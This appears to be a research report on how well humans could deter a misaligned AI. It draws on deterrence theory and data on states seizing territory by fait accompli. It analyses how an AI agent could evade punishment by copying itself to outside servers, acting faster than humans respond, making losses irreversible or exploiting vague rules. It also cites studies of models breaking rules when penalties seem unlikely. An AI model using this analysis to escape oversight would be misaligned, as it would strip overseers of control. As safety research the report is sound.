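# Faits accomplis and machine-speed action: a gap in the human deterrence of AI

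## What it would mean for humans to deter an AI

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade another party not to do something. The theory developed around war and nuclear weapons, where one government warns another of the consequences if it sends its army across a border. Some writers now ask whether humans could deter an artificial intelligence in the same way. They are mainly concerned with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept, because nobody can count on such a system to restrain itself.

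Suppose a company runs AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company has a rule that it will shut down any agent that copies itself to outside servers and retrain it, which means adjusting the model until it behaves differently. One agent has an aim that a copy beyond the company's reach would serve. Copying takes a few minutes, and an employee checks the logs every morning. By the time the employee sees what happened, the copy is running somewhere else, and shutting down the original won't stop it. Does the rule give the agent any reason not to copy itself?

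### How a threat is supposed to work

The company's rule is a deterrent threat. If the company discovered a copy and demanded that the agent delete it or face shutdown, that would be compellence, the use of a threat to make another party give something up or change what it is doing. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction to the subject for military officers, Biddle (2020) explains that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, while a compellent one needs a deadline because the target can otherwise put off complying forever. Compellence also has a poor record, even for strong states. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and put its success rate at about 35 percent. Successful deterrence is hard to observe. If the agent never copies itself, the company cannot tell whether the rule held it back or whether it was never inclined to do so.

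A threat can deter by promising to make an act fail (denial) or to make the actor suffer for it afterwards (punishment). The company could practice denial by blocking large outgoing transfers and telling its agents that it does so, but its actual rule is punishment. As McCallion (2025) notes in *Grand Strategy*, someone who threatens punishment accepts that they may be unable to stop the other side from getting what it wants, and can only make it lose more than it gains.

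Either kind of threat has to be credible, meaning that the threatener can carry it out and would choose to when the time came. For the company, ability means identifying the agent that made the copy and still having control of that agent. The company may be unwilling to act because the agent could be halfway through a job for a paying customer, retraining costs money, and nothing done to the original would recover the copy. McCallion stresses that ability and willingness count only as the adversary perceives them, so a company that has both but appears to have neither will not deter the agent. Greater strength does not guarantee that a threat will work, and Biddle gives the American failure to coerce North Vietnam as an example.

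The target also needs to know which actions cross the line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses states that might threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, asks for red lines that the threatener can state clearly and monitor. "Do not copy yourself to outside servers" is fairly clear, but it is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that leaves detailed notes on a public website from which another system could continue its work.

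A threat must also come with an assurance that the target will not suffer if it complies. This may be the hardest requirement for an AI company to meet, because AI companies routinely retire and retrain their models. An agent that expects retraining next month whatever it does has little to lose by breaking the rule now.

A little algebra shows how these pieces fit together. Let B be what the agent would gain from a successful copy and q the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let L be the agent's loss from shutdown and retraining, p the chance of suffering that loss if it makes the attempt, and r the chance of suffering it anyway. Trying is worth qB − pL to the agent, and refraining is worth −rL. The threat deters only if

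(p − r) × L > q × B.

Denial lowers q. Punishment works through p and L, and the company's ability and willingness to punish both affect p. Assurance keeps r low. If r is as large as p, the left side is zero and no penalty is severe enough to deter the agent. All of these are the agent's estimates, which may differ a good deal from the company's.

### What humans could take away from an AI

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that can either buy a resource from humans or steal it, and lists penalties humans might impose for theft: fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of any bond the AI had posted for good behavior. Humans could also shut down or retrain the AI.

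These penalties affect an AI in different ways. A fine or a withheld payment matters only to an AI that holds property and has some use for it. Cutting an AI's computing power or access leaves it running but able to do less. A system survives retraining, but judged by the goals it has now, retraining may be as bad as shutdown, since afterwards nothing may be left that pursues them.

Shutdown can also work without deterring anybody. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1966 book *Arms and Influence* supplied much of this vocabulary, observed that a jail meant to confine criminals succeeds according to how many it holds, while a jail meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when it has few to hold. Likewise, a company that switches off a misbehaving agent has stopped it, even if the agent never considered the rule. The company has deterred the agent only if the prospect of being switched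 off changed what the agent did beforehand.

### What must be true of the AI

Schelling remarks in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that threats of damage will not work against "an unmanned vehicle". A driver who wants the right of way at a crossing can hope that the other driver values his car or his limbs, but an empty car has no driver to threaten. Most software is like the empty car. A threat can matter to an AI only if the AI has goals, foresees the consequences of its actions, and has something to lose.

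A "goal" here need only be a steady tendency to choose whatever brings about some result. Thompson expects advanced systems to have goals by design, because the point of buying one is to give it an objective and let it work out the steps. Goldstein argues along similar lines in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), but holds that strategic conflict makes sense only between humans and an AI that has goals conflicting with theirs, can take other agents' likely decisions into account when it plans, and has roughly human-level power. A much weaker system poses little danger, while a vastly stronger one would have almost no reason to heed human threats.

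There is some evidence of foresight in present systems. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), language models played a repeated game in which each could put tokens into a common pool or keep them. Cooperation commonly collapsed in the last round, and one agent explained that no further punishment could follow. Deterrence requires an agent to reason about future punishment in this way, but the same reasoning lets the agent recognize when a threat no longer applies.

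*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested more directly whether models weigh penalties. The study gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant, under an environmental regulation that required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying cost an extra $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the rule was a plain command that mentioned no penalty. Its compliance fell to 34 percent when it was also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100 percent with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. This fits a comparison of expected costs, since an unlikely $2,400 fine costs less on average than a certain $2,400 premium, while a $7,200 fine costs more once the chance of paying it exceeds one in three. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash,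 obeyed the same command every time, with or without the small fine.

Some models behave as deterrence theory predicts, and for them a weak threat can be worse than none, because it leads them to weigh the penalty against the benefit instead of treating the act as forbidden. But the fine in this experiment would fall on the company, so the results are weak evidence about how the models would respond to a penalty aimed at themselves.

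Other results look less like weighing. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Threats cannot deter a model that never gives in to them. A model that gives in to every threat may look deterred, but its compliance depends little on what the threatener could do to it.

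The remaining condition is that the AI has something to lose. Schelling wrote that suffering requires a victim that "can feel pain or has something to lose", so an AI could meet this condition whether or not it has feelings. An AI pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if it is switched off or loses computing power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence: very different final goals make the same intermediate ones useful, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. They usually cite it as a reason to fear capable AI, but it also gives humans something they can threaten to take away.

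How well the threat of shutdown deters an AI depends on what the AI is trying to preserve. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a simple game between an AI and human authorities in which the AI receives a payoff of zero if humans shut it down. Zero is a natural assumption for an agent that exists in one place, but it may be wrong for the agent in the opening example. If that agent cares about its goal being pursued, and a copy is already pursuing it elsewhere, the agent loses little when humans shut down the original.

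Humans also can't look up what an AI values. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes about states and their weapons, but points out that deterrence requires knowing what the adversary values and that even engineers struggle to trace how their models reach a decision. The evidence from behavior is mixed. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), researchers placed pairs of agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly shared its energy. These are older models in an artificial setting, and a threat based on an effect that shrinks so much when the prompt is reworded would be unreliable.

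Deterrence of AI has so far been mostly absent outside the laboratory. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines incidents from 2026 in which AI agents in training or evaluation reached outside systems and people reacted late. Classical deterrence requires an actor that anticipates a sanction, and the paper found nothing in the record that corresponds to a sanction. The consequences fell on developers, their partners and the victims, and none fell on the AI. The incidents don't show whether a clear threat would have changed anything.

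*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a capable AI outside human control probably would not share the incentives on which threats rely, and that sanctions and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could replicate and secure its own computing power. The claim about incentives is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of such an AI as self-preserving, since self-preservation is an incentive that threats can use. The claim about replication is stronger because it concerns what humans could still do to the AI, whatever the AI wanted.

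### Shooting, threatening or grabbing

The discussion so far has covered threats made by humans. An AI that wants something humans hold must also choose between the two methods Schelling distinguishes, taking it by brute force or coercing humans into giving it up. Brute force has to overcome the other side's strength but can ignore its wishes, whereas coercion has to influence those wishes, so the victim makes the final decision and may refuse.

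The political scientist Dan Altman adds a third option, which he illustrates with a robber who wants a wallet. The robber can shoot the owner and take it, which is brute force in the narrow sense of imposing an outcome by disabling or destroying the other side's power to resist. He can point the gun and demand it, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and run, which is a fait accompli, a limited gain taken without consent in the hope that the loser will accept it and not escalate. The owner can still give chase or start a fight, but the robber is betting that the owner will decide the wallet isn't worth it. Altman's data suggest that states usually gain territory by fait accompli.

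An AI could in principle use any of the three. It might disable humanity's means of responding, which is the catastrophe that most writing on the subject describes. It might make demands and back them with threats. Or, like the agent in the example, it might quickly take one thing and leave humans to decide whether to fight over it. The argument that human deterrence has a gap concerns this last possibility and has four steps.

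1. An AI whose goals conflict with human ones may prefer taking to bargaining. A demand would reveal what it is after and leave the decision with humans.
2. It may finish before humans respond. They need time to detect an act, attribute it, decide what to do and do it. This is their response time, and an action that an AI completes before it has run out is a machine-speed action.
3. The result may be irreversible, so that no later response can win back what humans have lost. A copy on servers that nobody can identify would be one example.
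4. A response known to come too late may not deter. If the AI can foresee that humans will be able to punish the act but not to undo it, the threat may carry little weight at the only moment when it could have made a difference, which is before the AI acts.

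## How states take territory: the fait accompli and its record

Altman bases his claim that states usually gain territory by seizing it, not by threatening its holder, on a count of cases since the end of the First World War. Seizures of disputed land outnumber transfers made under threat by about nine to one. This seems to weigh against relying on threats, but how heavily depends on what Altman counted and what no such count could include.

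### What makes a gain a fait accompli

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines a fait accompli as imposing "a limited gain without permission", in the hope that the other side "will relent rather than escalate in response". This definition excludes coercion, because the gain is taken without permission, and brute force, because the gain is limited. Altman adds that a state can seize the gain even if nobody believes its threats, although credibility helps the state keep it.

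Russia's seizure of Crimea meets every part of the definition of a fait accompli. In February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took control of the Ukrainian peninsula, and in March Russia annexed it. Russia did this without first defeating the Ukrainian army or threatening to attack unless Ukraine gave up Crimea. It left most of Ukraine's forces alone and bet that neither Ukraine nor NATO would attack to recover the peninsula. Neither did at the time, and ten years later Russia still held Crimea. The full-scale invasion of 2022 was different because Russia set out to defeat the Ukrainian army in battle.

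Argentina made a similar bet in April 1982 and lost. It landed troops on the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it claims, and overpowered the small garrison within a day. Argentina's military rulers expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Instead, Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands by mid-June, in a war that killed about 900 people. The seizure still counts as a fait accompli, although the term means "accomplished fact" and the gain lasted only ten weeks. The definition depends on what the taker hoped for, not on how the victim responded, and Argentina imposed a limited gain in the hope that Britain would accept it. Leaving such failures out of a count would make seizing territory look much safer than it is.

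Munich is Altman's example of coercion. In September 1938 Hitler threatened war unless Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, its mostly German-speaking borderlands. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to the transfer, and the Czechoslovak government, which had no seat at the conference, gave in. German troops moved in, as Russian troops later did in Crimea, but only after Czechoslovakia had consented. Its consent was arguably not free, but it could have refused while it still held the land and its border fortifications, and Germany would then have had to start the fighting. Ukraine could decide how to respond only after it had lost Crimea, when trying to recover it would have meant attacking Russian troops.

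Altman classes Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as brute force rather than a fait accompli, even though it was fast and took most of the world by surprise. Iraq overran the entire country in about two days. Saddam Hussein may well have hoped that other governments would accept the result, but the gain was not limited, and it left Kuwait with almost no means of responding on its own.

Surprise is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a fait accompli. Altman notes only that the strategy often exploits surprise, and asks whether China's building of artificial islands in the South China Sea is better understood as coercion or as a fait accompli. That work took years and was visible in satellite pictures. If it qualifies, an act can be slow and visible and still be a fait accompli, provided that nobody is willing to stop it before it is finished. Speed is one way an AI could achieve a fait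 accompli, but the definition doesn't require it.

Some writers use the term more broadly. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on states that expand in small steps, applies it to any deliberate change to the status quo made without the adversary's prior consent. A longer patrol route or a new fortification would count, as well as an occupation. The defining feature is that the adversary must decide whether to accept the change or try to reverse it. The gain need not be small, and the state making it need not be hoping to avoid a fight.

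Both definitions cover the agent that copies itself to an outside server, because it has changed the situation without the company's consent and left the company free to respond. If the copy then disables the company's ability to shut anything down, the broader definition still covers the case, but under Altman's the agent has moved from a fait accompli to brute force. This report uses Altman's definition because the gap in deterrence it examines concerns losses that leave humans able to respond.

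### How the study built its data

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, chose territory as the best single issue on which to compare faits accomplis with coercion. One practical advantage is that control of land leaves a historical record. It is much harder to establish who gained from a change in trade policy, or whether a threat contributed to the change.

The study defines a land grab as any military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. This excludes a raid that destroys a border post and then withdraws, or a patrol that strays across a line and turns back. A coerced cession requires a publicly declared threat that leads the target to hand over territory. The study excludes attempts to conquer whole states from both categories because Altman treats them as brute force. It therefore omits Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, although few seizures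 of territory since 1945 have had larger consequences.

Altman assembled the list of land grabs from scratch. The information on threats draws on the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset for 1918–2001, which Sechser (2011) compiled from earlier datasets on crises and disputes, collections of case studies, and encyclopedic histories of conflict. The dataset contains 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way and backed the demand with a threat of military force.

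Sechser leaves out cases in which the threatener had already taken what it was demanding. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a small Aegean island, which Greeks call Imia and Turks call Kardak, each warning the other to drop its claim. Sechser excludes these incidents because the target could have complied by doing nothing. Such warnings protect a new status quo, so they are closer to deterrence than to compellence. Under this rule, when a state seizes land and then tells the owner to accept the loss, the seizure counts as a land grab and the warning doesn't also count as a successful threat.

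States sometimes use both a threat and a fait accompli in the same dispute, unlike the robber in Altman's illustration, who chooses one. A state may demand territory, be refused and then take the land anyway. Sechser records such a case as a failed threat followed by a gain through force, but it could also count as a land grab if the seizure was limited.

### What the count shows

A manuscript version of Altman's study covers 1918 to 2015 and contains 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions. The published abstract extends to 2016 and has slightly higher totals, 112 and 13. The manuscript's figures break down as follows.

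| | Land grabs | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, 1918–2015 | 105 | 12 |
| Cases since 1945 | 75 | 1 |
| Taker held the territory when the dispute ended | 52 | 12 |
| Taker held it without interruption for ten years | 42 | 4 |

The imbalance is much greater in the later period. Before 1945 there were 30 land grabs and 11 coerced cessions, a ratio of less than three to one. The ratio then rose to 75 to 1 because coerced cessions all but disappeared, while land grabs continued at roughly the same pace, a little over one a year. The number of states grew a great deal after 1945, so the rate of land grabs per state must have fallen.

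Altman classes 28 of the 105 grabs as immediate retaliation, in which a state that has just lost one piece of territory takes another. Japan might retaliate this way in the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that it controls and China claims. If China seized only the largest island, Altman suggests, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still vacant, and so avoid both attacking and giving in. The remaining 77 grabs, in which a state made the first move, still outnumber coerced cessions by more than six to one.

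Of those 77 initial grabs, 28 (36 percent) led to war. This is a high failure rate, since the taker had usually hoped to avoid war. The taker could still keep the land by winning the war, and it could also lose the land without a war by backing down.

The risk of war was much lower for islands. Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 without repeats, and only the Falklands seizure led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure in the century Altman examined. Since island seizures so rarely led to war, the risk for mainland seizures must have been considerably higher than the overall figure of 36 percent.

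The seizing state still held the territory when the dispute ended in only about half of the 105 cases, and kept it without interruption for ten years in 40 percent. The ten-year figure is provisional for seizures after 2005, including Crimea, because the data ended in 2015, before ten years had passed.

All 12 cessions succeeded by the first measure because Altman counts a case as a coerced cession only once the target has handed over the territory. Their later record is poor. Germany, for example, lost the Sudetenland in 1945, less than seven years after Munich. But with only twelve cases, most of them from the years around the Second World War, this record is weak evidence that land gained by threats is generally harder to keep.

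### Whether the comparison is fair

The headline figures for land grabs and threats use different counting rules. A land grab counts once troops take the territory, even if they lose it a week later, but a threat counts only if it produces a cession. Germany's threats against Poland in 1939 produced none, so they are not among the twelve threats counted. Argentina's seizure of the Falklands counts as a land grab, although it held the islands for only ten weeks.

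One remedy is to compare only gains that lasted. Among these, land grabs lead by 42 to 4, about ten to one, so the finding that states mostly gain territory by taking it still holds.

Another approach is to compare attempts, which gives a quite different result. Of Sechser's 210 threats, 123 included a territorial demand. That is more than the number of land grabs in the manuscript, even though Sechser's data stop fourteen years earlier. Sechser defines territorial demands more broadly than Altman defines cessions, and includes demands that an opponent withdraw its troops from a disputed area. Fewer than 123 of the threats must therefore have been aimed at getting a state to give up land for good. But even half that number would mean that states tried to gain territory by threat quite often, so it seems wrong to conclude from Altman's totals that governments rarely think of demanding it.

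Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats, or 41 percent. This is a little above the 35 percent success rate for compellence that Biddle cites, and not far below the share of land grabs that takers still held when the dispute ended. But the 41 percent covers demands of every kind, including changes of policy, payment of reparations and the removal of leaders. Dividing Altman's 12 cessions by Sechser's 123 territorial threats would give a success rate of only 10 percent, which would be too low because many of those threats did not demand a cession. The true rate for demands to hand over land probably lies between the two figures. Calculating it would require identifying which of the 123 episodes involved a demand for land.

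Sechser's data also suggest that powerful states are no better at getting what they want through threats. Threats worked 36 percent of the time when the threatener spent more on its military than the target, and 60 percent of the time when it did not. Nuclear states that threatened non-nuclear ones got full compliance in 6 of 33 cases. Sechser warns that these are simple correlations. Powerful states may make larger demands, or targets may resist them more because giving in to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation. Whatever the cause, a state that could easily seize a piece of land can't assume that it could get the land as easily by threatening the owner.

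The count of cessions probably also misses some coercion. Altman and Sechser both require an explicit threat, because otherwise researchers would have to guess what each side understood. If a weak state gives up a strip of land in negotiations because both sides know what its neighbor's army could do, there is no explicit threat to record. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. Including them would narrow the gap between the number of faits accomplis and the number of cessions under threat, but closing it would take a great many.

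A more serious limit is that Altman's list contains only land grabs that happened, not those that threats prevented. His data would be the same whether governments had seriously considered an initial grab on 100 occasions between 1918 and 2015 and gone ahead on 77, or had considered it on 5,000 occasions and gone ahead on the same 77. Deterrence would have a dismal record in the first case, but in the second, threats or something else would have held governments back more than 98 percent of the time.

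Sechser points out that some of the most important deterrent threats work without being stated, which makes the missing cases even harder to recover. We can therefore learn from the land-grab record how states gain territory, but not how often the prospect of retaliation stops them from trying. It is a misreading to cite the nine-to-one ratio as a failure rate for deterrence.

The threats that land grabs defied were also often unclear. An earlier study, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015), found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, by which Altman means either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of border whose exact position was ambiguous. A victim's warning is easy to get around in such places because the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed the line.

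The same study describes crises as contests in which each side looks for weak points in the other's red lines and takes as much as it can without openly firing. Its two main cases are the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two-thirds figure doesn't prove that ambiguity makes seizure more likely, because disputed territory is more likely than other territory to have unclear borders. Proving that would require knowing what share of all disputed territory was gray, including the parts that nobody seized. But the figure does mean that the typical land grab does not test a clear threat backed by obvious force. An AI company that issued a vague rule about copying would be in much the same position as a state with an ambiguous border. A company with a precise rule could hope to do better than the historical average, but these data don't show how much better.

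Altman doubts that a clear declaratory policy is sufficient, calling it "no panacea". The 2018 presentation argues that a threat strong enough to prevent an all-out attack may do little to prevent a small seizure. It notes that nuclear powers have fought each other twice, both times over limited territory: China and the Soviet Union over a river island in 1969, and India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. In Kargil, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. India's arsenal did not deter the seizure, presumably because nobody expected India to start a nuclear war over the posts. India recovered the ground through weeks of conventional fighting and diplomatic pressure.

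Two episodes are too few to support a general theory, but they show that even the largest available threat may do nothing to prevent a small loss. An AI agent might believe a government's threat to destroy every data center in the country if an AI tried to seize power, yet could still reasonably ignore that threat when considering whether to make one unauthorized copy.

### How conquest changed after 1945

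Many scholars have held that conquest declined steeply after the Second World War because states came to accept a norm of territorial integrity, the rule against taking another country's land by force. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) tested this view against a more complete list of conquest attempts that also included attempts to take whole states.

Attempts to conquer entire countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of countries remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and then tried to avoid a war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and seizures of such places have not declined. The Economist, using Altman's data, found that violent attempts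 to take territory fell from about one a year to almost none when small islands and unpopulated areas are excluded.

Altman concludes that a constraint on aggression likely to cause a war holds states back, and that a general acceptance of existing borders explains little. On this view, conquest changed because war declined, while the older view was that war declined because conquest changed. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, agrees that wars increasingly take the form of faits accomplis and that the territorial integrity norm does not adequately explain the change. O'Mahoney also notes that other states often refuse to recognize the results as legal. A state that takes land may therefore keep it for decades without getting everything ownership normally brings, and Crimea is again an example.

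The shift toward small seizures could mean that states are avoiding the large conquests that would provoke a war, which is what one would expect if the threat of war worked. It could also mean that they are finding whatever the threat doesn't cover and taking it. Both readings can be right, and Altman's finding about the constraint on war-prone aggression fits both. The first is less reassuring for AI than for states, because a small seizure by an AI can grow. An uninhabited islet is still an uninhabited islet ten years after a state takes it, but a copy of an AI on a rented server might earn money, acquire more computing power and make further copies. A loss that is too small to provoke retaliation on the day it happens can therefore become large later.

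Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which Cornell University Press published in 2026, extends the record to 2024 with data on 175 conquest attempts since 1918. If Altman uses "conquest attempt" as in the 2020 article, that figure covers attempts to take whole states as well as parts of them, so it is not an update of the 112 land grabs. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary from Dartmouth College's international affairs institute, the book finds that the fait accompli has become the predominant form of conquest, and that many of the wars since 1945 were set off by miscalculated faits accomplis, in which the taker expected the victim to give way but the victim fought.

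These miscalculations show that a state may attempt a fait accompli even when the victim has a good response. Britain had the ability and the will to retake the Falklands, and it did so, but these did not prevent the seizure because the government in Buenos Aires did not believe in them. As McCallion points out, a threat works only as the adversary perceives it. Similarly, an AI company could have an excellent plan for hunting down stray copies and still lose one to an agent that did not know about the plan or thought the company would never fund it.

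In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the material value of the land and the ethnicity of its inhabitants mostly can't explain why disputes since 1945 have escalated. In their view, states more often take territory "to be seen seizing it". They trace many attempts to military officers who seize small pieces of disputed land to win promotion or political office, especially where the military is politically powerful. They test this theory statistically on territorial disputes between 1965 and 2000. *Taking Territory* also gives image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions as common motives.

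*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the Falklands among its cases, finds that turbulence at home makes land grabs more likely. It also finds that leaders who are at high risk of overthrow and poorly informed about the other side make worse-judged grabs that are more likely to escalate. The Argentine government of 1982, which was unpopular and facing an economic crisis, fits that description well.

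If this research is right, many land grabs made sense for an officer or a leader but not for their country. A threat to punish the country would have done little to deter people who expected to gain personally. An AI may have no equivalent of a promotion to win or unrest at home to contain, so the rate at which states have seized land is a poor guide to how often an AI would seize anything. An AI without such motives might do so less often, because it would have fewer reasons to make a pointless grab, or more often, because it might be better than a frightened military government at picking the grabs that humans would let pass.

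## Why a threat weakens once the act is done

Anyone who attempts a fait accompli is betting that the victim will choose not to respond once the act is done. This bet failed for Argentina in the Falklands but succeeded for Russia in Crimea, at least at the time. The victim's choice depends on what it would lose by responding and what it could still recover, and both may have changed considerably since it made its threat.

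### A game of trading or stealing

Thompson's model of an AI that can buy a resource or steal it shows how this later decision affects the earlier one. In the June 2026 version, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc, which humans own. The humans are strong enough to punish the AI through their government but not to take away its ability to steal.

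The AI moves first. It can trade money, effort or computing power for the zinc at the market rate, or it can steal the zinc. If it steals, the humans either do nothing or spend resources to sanction it, which means taking back the zinc and imposing a penalty.

Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, and the argument depends only on their order, but numbers make the game easier to follow. Suppose the AI gains 3 by trading. If it steals, it gains 8 if the humans do nothing and loses 5 if they sanction it. For the humans, H is the harm of letting the theft stand, and C is the burden of sanctioning the AI, which includes both recovering what it stole and penalizing it.

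Game theorists solve a game like this backwards. They work out what the last player would do, then assume that the earlier player foresees it. Here the humans move last, after the theft. If H is 10 and C is 4, they lose 4 by sanctioning and 10 by doing nothing, so they sanction. The AI foresees this and trades, because it would gain 3 from trading and lose 5 from stealing. If C is 12 instead, the humans would lose 12 by sanctioning and 10 by doing nothing, so they do nothing. The AI then steals, because it gains 8 from stealing and would gain only 3 from trading.

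The sanction is therefore credible only if C is less than H. A harsher penalty doesn't help. With C at 12, the AI would steal even if it would lose 500 under the sanction, because it does not expect the humans to impose the sanction. Thompson accepts that humans may sensibly let some thefts pass, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

The game assumes that the humans always notice the theft and know who did it, and that each side knows the other's payoffs. Even under these favorable assumptions, the humans will not carry out a threat that would harm them more than the theft did.

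### When humans can recover only part of the loss

In Thompson's game the sanction also recovers the stolen zinc, and the result depends heavily on this. Humans who sanction lose only C, because they get the zinc back. Suppose they lose 3 by taking it back and another 1 by imposing the penalty. Once the theft has happened, the humans would do best to take back the zinc and skip the penalty, because the penalty would gain them nothing.

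Thompson doesn't consider partial recovery, but it is easy to add. Let r be the recoverable share, the part of the loss that a response can still win back. It runs from 0, when nothing is recoverable, to 1, when everything is. (In the earlier inequality about the copying agent, r meant something else, the agent's chance of being shut down anyway.) Humans who sanction now bear the cost C and also the part of the loss that they cannot recover, (1 − r) × H. If they do nothing, they lose H. Sanctioning is better only if C + (1 − r) × H is less than H, which simplifies to

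C < r × H.

With H at 10 and C at 4, the threat stops being credible when r falls below 0.4.

| Recoverable share | Human loss if they sanction | Human loss if they do nothing | Do they sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 0.3 | 11 | 10 | No |
| 0 | 14 | 10 | No |

The bottom row of the table resembles a later version of Thompson's model, in which the AI is too strong for any government to punish. Humans never try to sanction that AI, because they would still lose the zinc and the attempt would leave them worse off. But in the table, humans would leave the AI alone even if they could hurt it badly, because hurting it would not bring anything back.

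A larger loss does not necessarily make the threat more credible either. If H is 100 but r is only 0.03, a response that costs 4 recovers just 3. It seems odd that people would respond to a theft of 10 but ignore a theft of 100, and in practice they might respond to the larger theft too, because people also punish out of anger. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) suggests that someone might make a costly threat believable by pretending to have a strong desire for revenge, though he thinks this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. An angry company could therefore make a more credible threat than a calculating one, if the AI expects the anger to last until the company has to act.

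The AI may also be able to reduce r by stealing things that are hard to get back or by quickly using up what it steals. If it has turned 70 percent of the zinc into paperclips by the time anyone arrives, and melting them down isn't worthwhile, r is 0.3 and the humans do best not to pursue the matter.

A threat's credibility depends on the value of r when humans respond, so an hour's delay can undermine it. While the agent in the opening example is still copying itself, the company can prevent the whole loss by cutting the connection, but by the next morning there may be nothing left to recover.

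### Three senses of "irreversible"

Some acts can't be undone. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, the hospital can delete the page, but it can't make readers forget what they saw. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. It classes deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. In its scheme, restoring the earlier state exactly requires a full record of that state, the authority to restore it, and assurance that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup provides only the record. Stopping the agent doesn't help either, because canceling its command does not remove data already copied (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026).

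Ordinary agents can carry out acts of this kind. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They judged that 203 of the tools have some outside effect and that 115 of those are irreversible. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When one of the two reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the rest put the tool in a less reversible class. The count covers available tools, not how often agents use them.

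Humans could undo other acts, but only at a cost greater than the loss. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, considers three ways humans might respond to a dangerous AI that had spread across the world's computers: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialized AI tools deployed against the rogue system. A Vox article about this research notes that killing such an AI might require killing large parts of the internet. Nobody would do that to remove one stray copy from a rented server, because C would be far greater than H even if the copy were removed completely (r = 1). Vermeer has in mind an AI that poses an imminent catastrophe, in which case H might be greater than C.

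*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on how agents can revise their work partway through a task, combines these two senses. It calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive. An engineer deciding when an agent should ask permission may not need to separate the two senses, but an analysis of deterrence does. A cheaper method of recovery or a larger loss can make the threat credible if undoing the act is merely expensive, but neither makes a difference if undoing it is impossible, because r is then zero.

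Other acts can be undone only for a limited time. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. This was a mistake, not a theft, but it shows how much can depend on a time limit. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, that customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used an older programming interface, which deleted the data immediately with no undo. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to that interface.

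A company that checks its logs every morning would catch a deletion made through the dashboard in plenty of time to undo it, but it could not have undone one made through the older interface, even if it had noticed within a minute.

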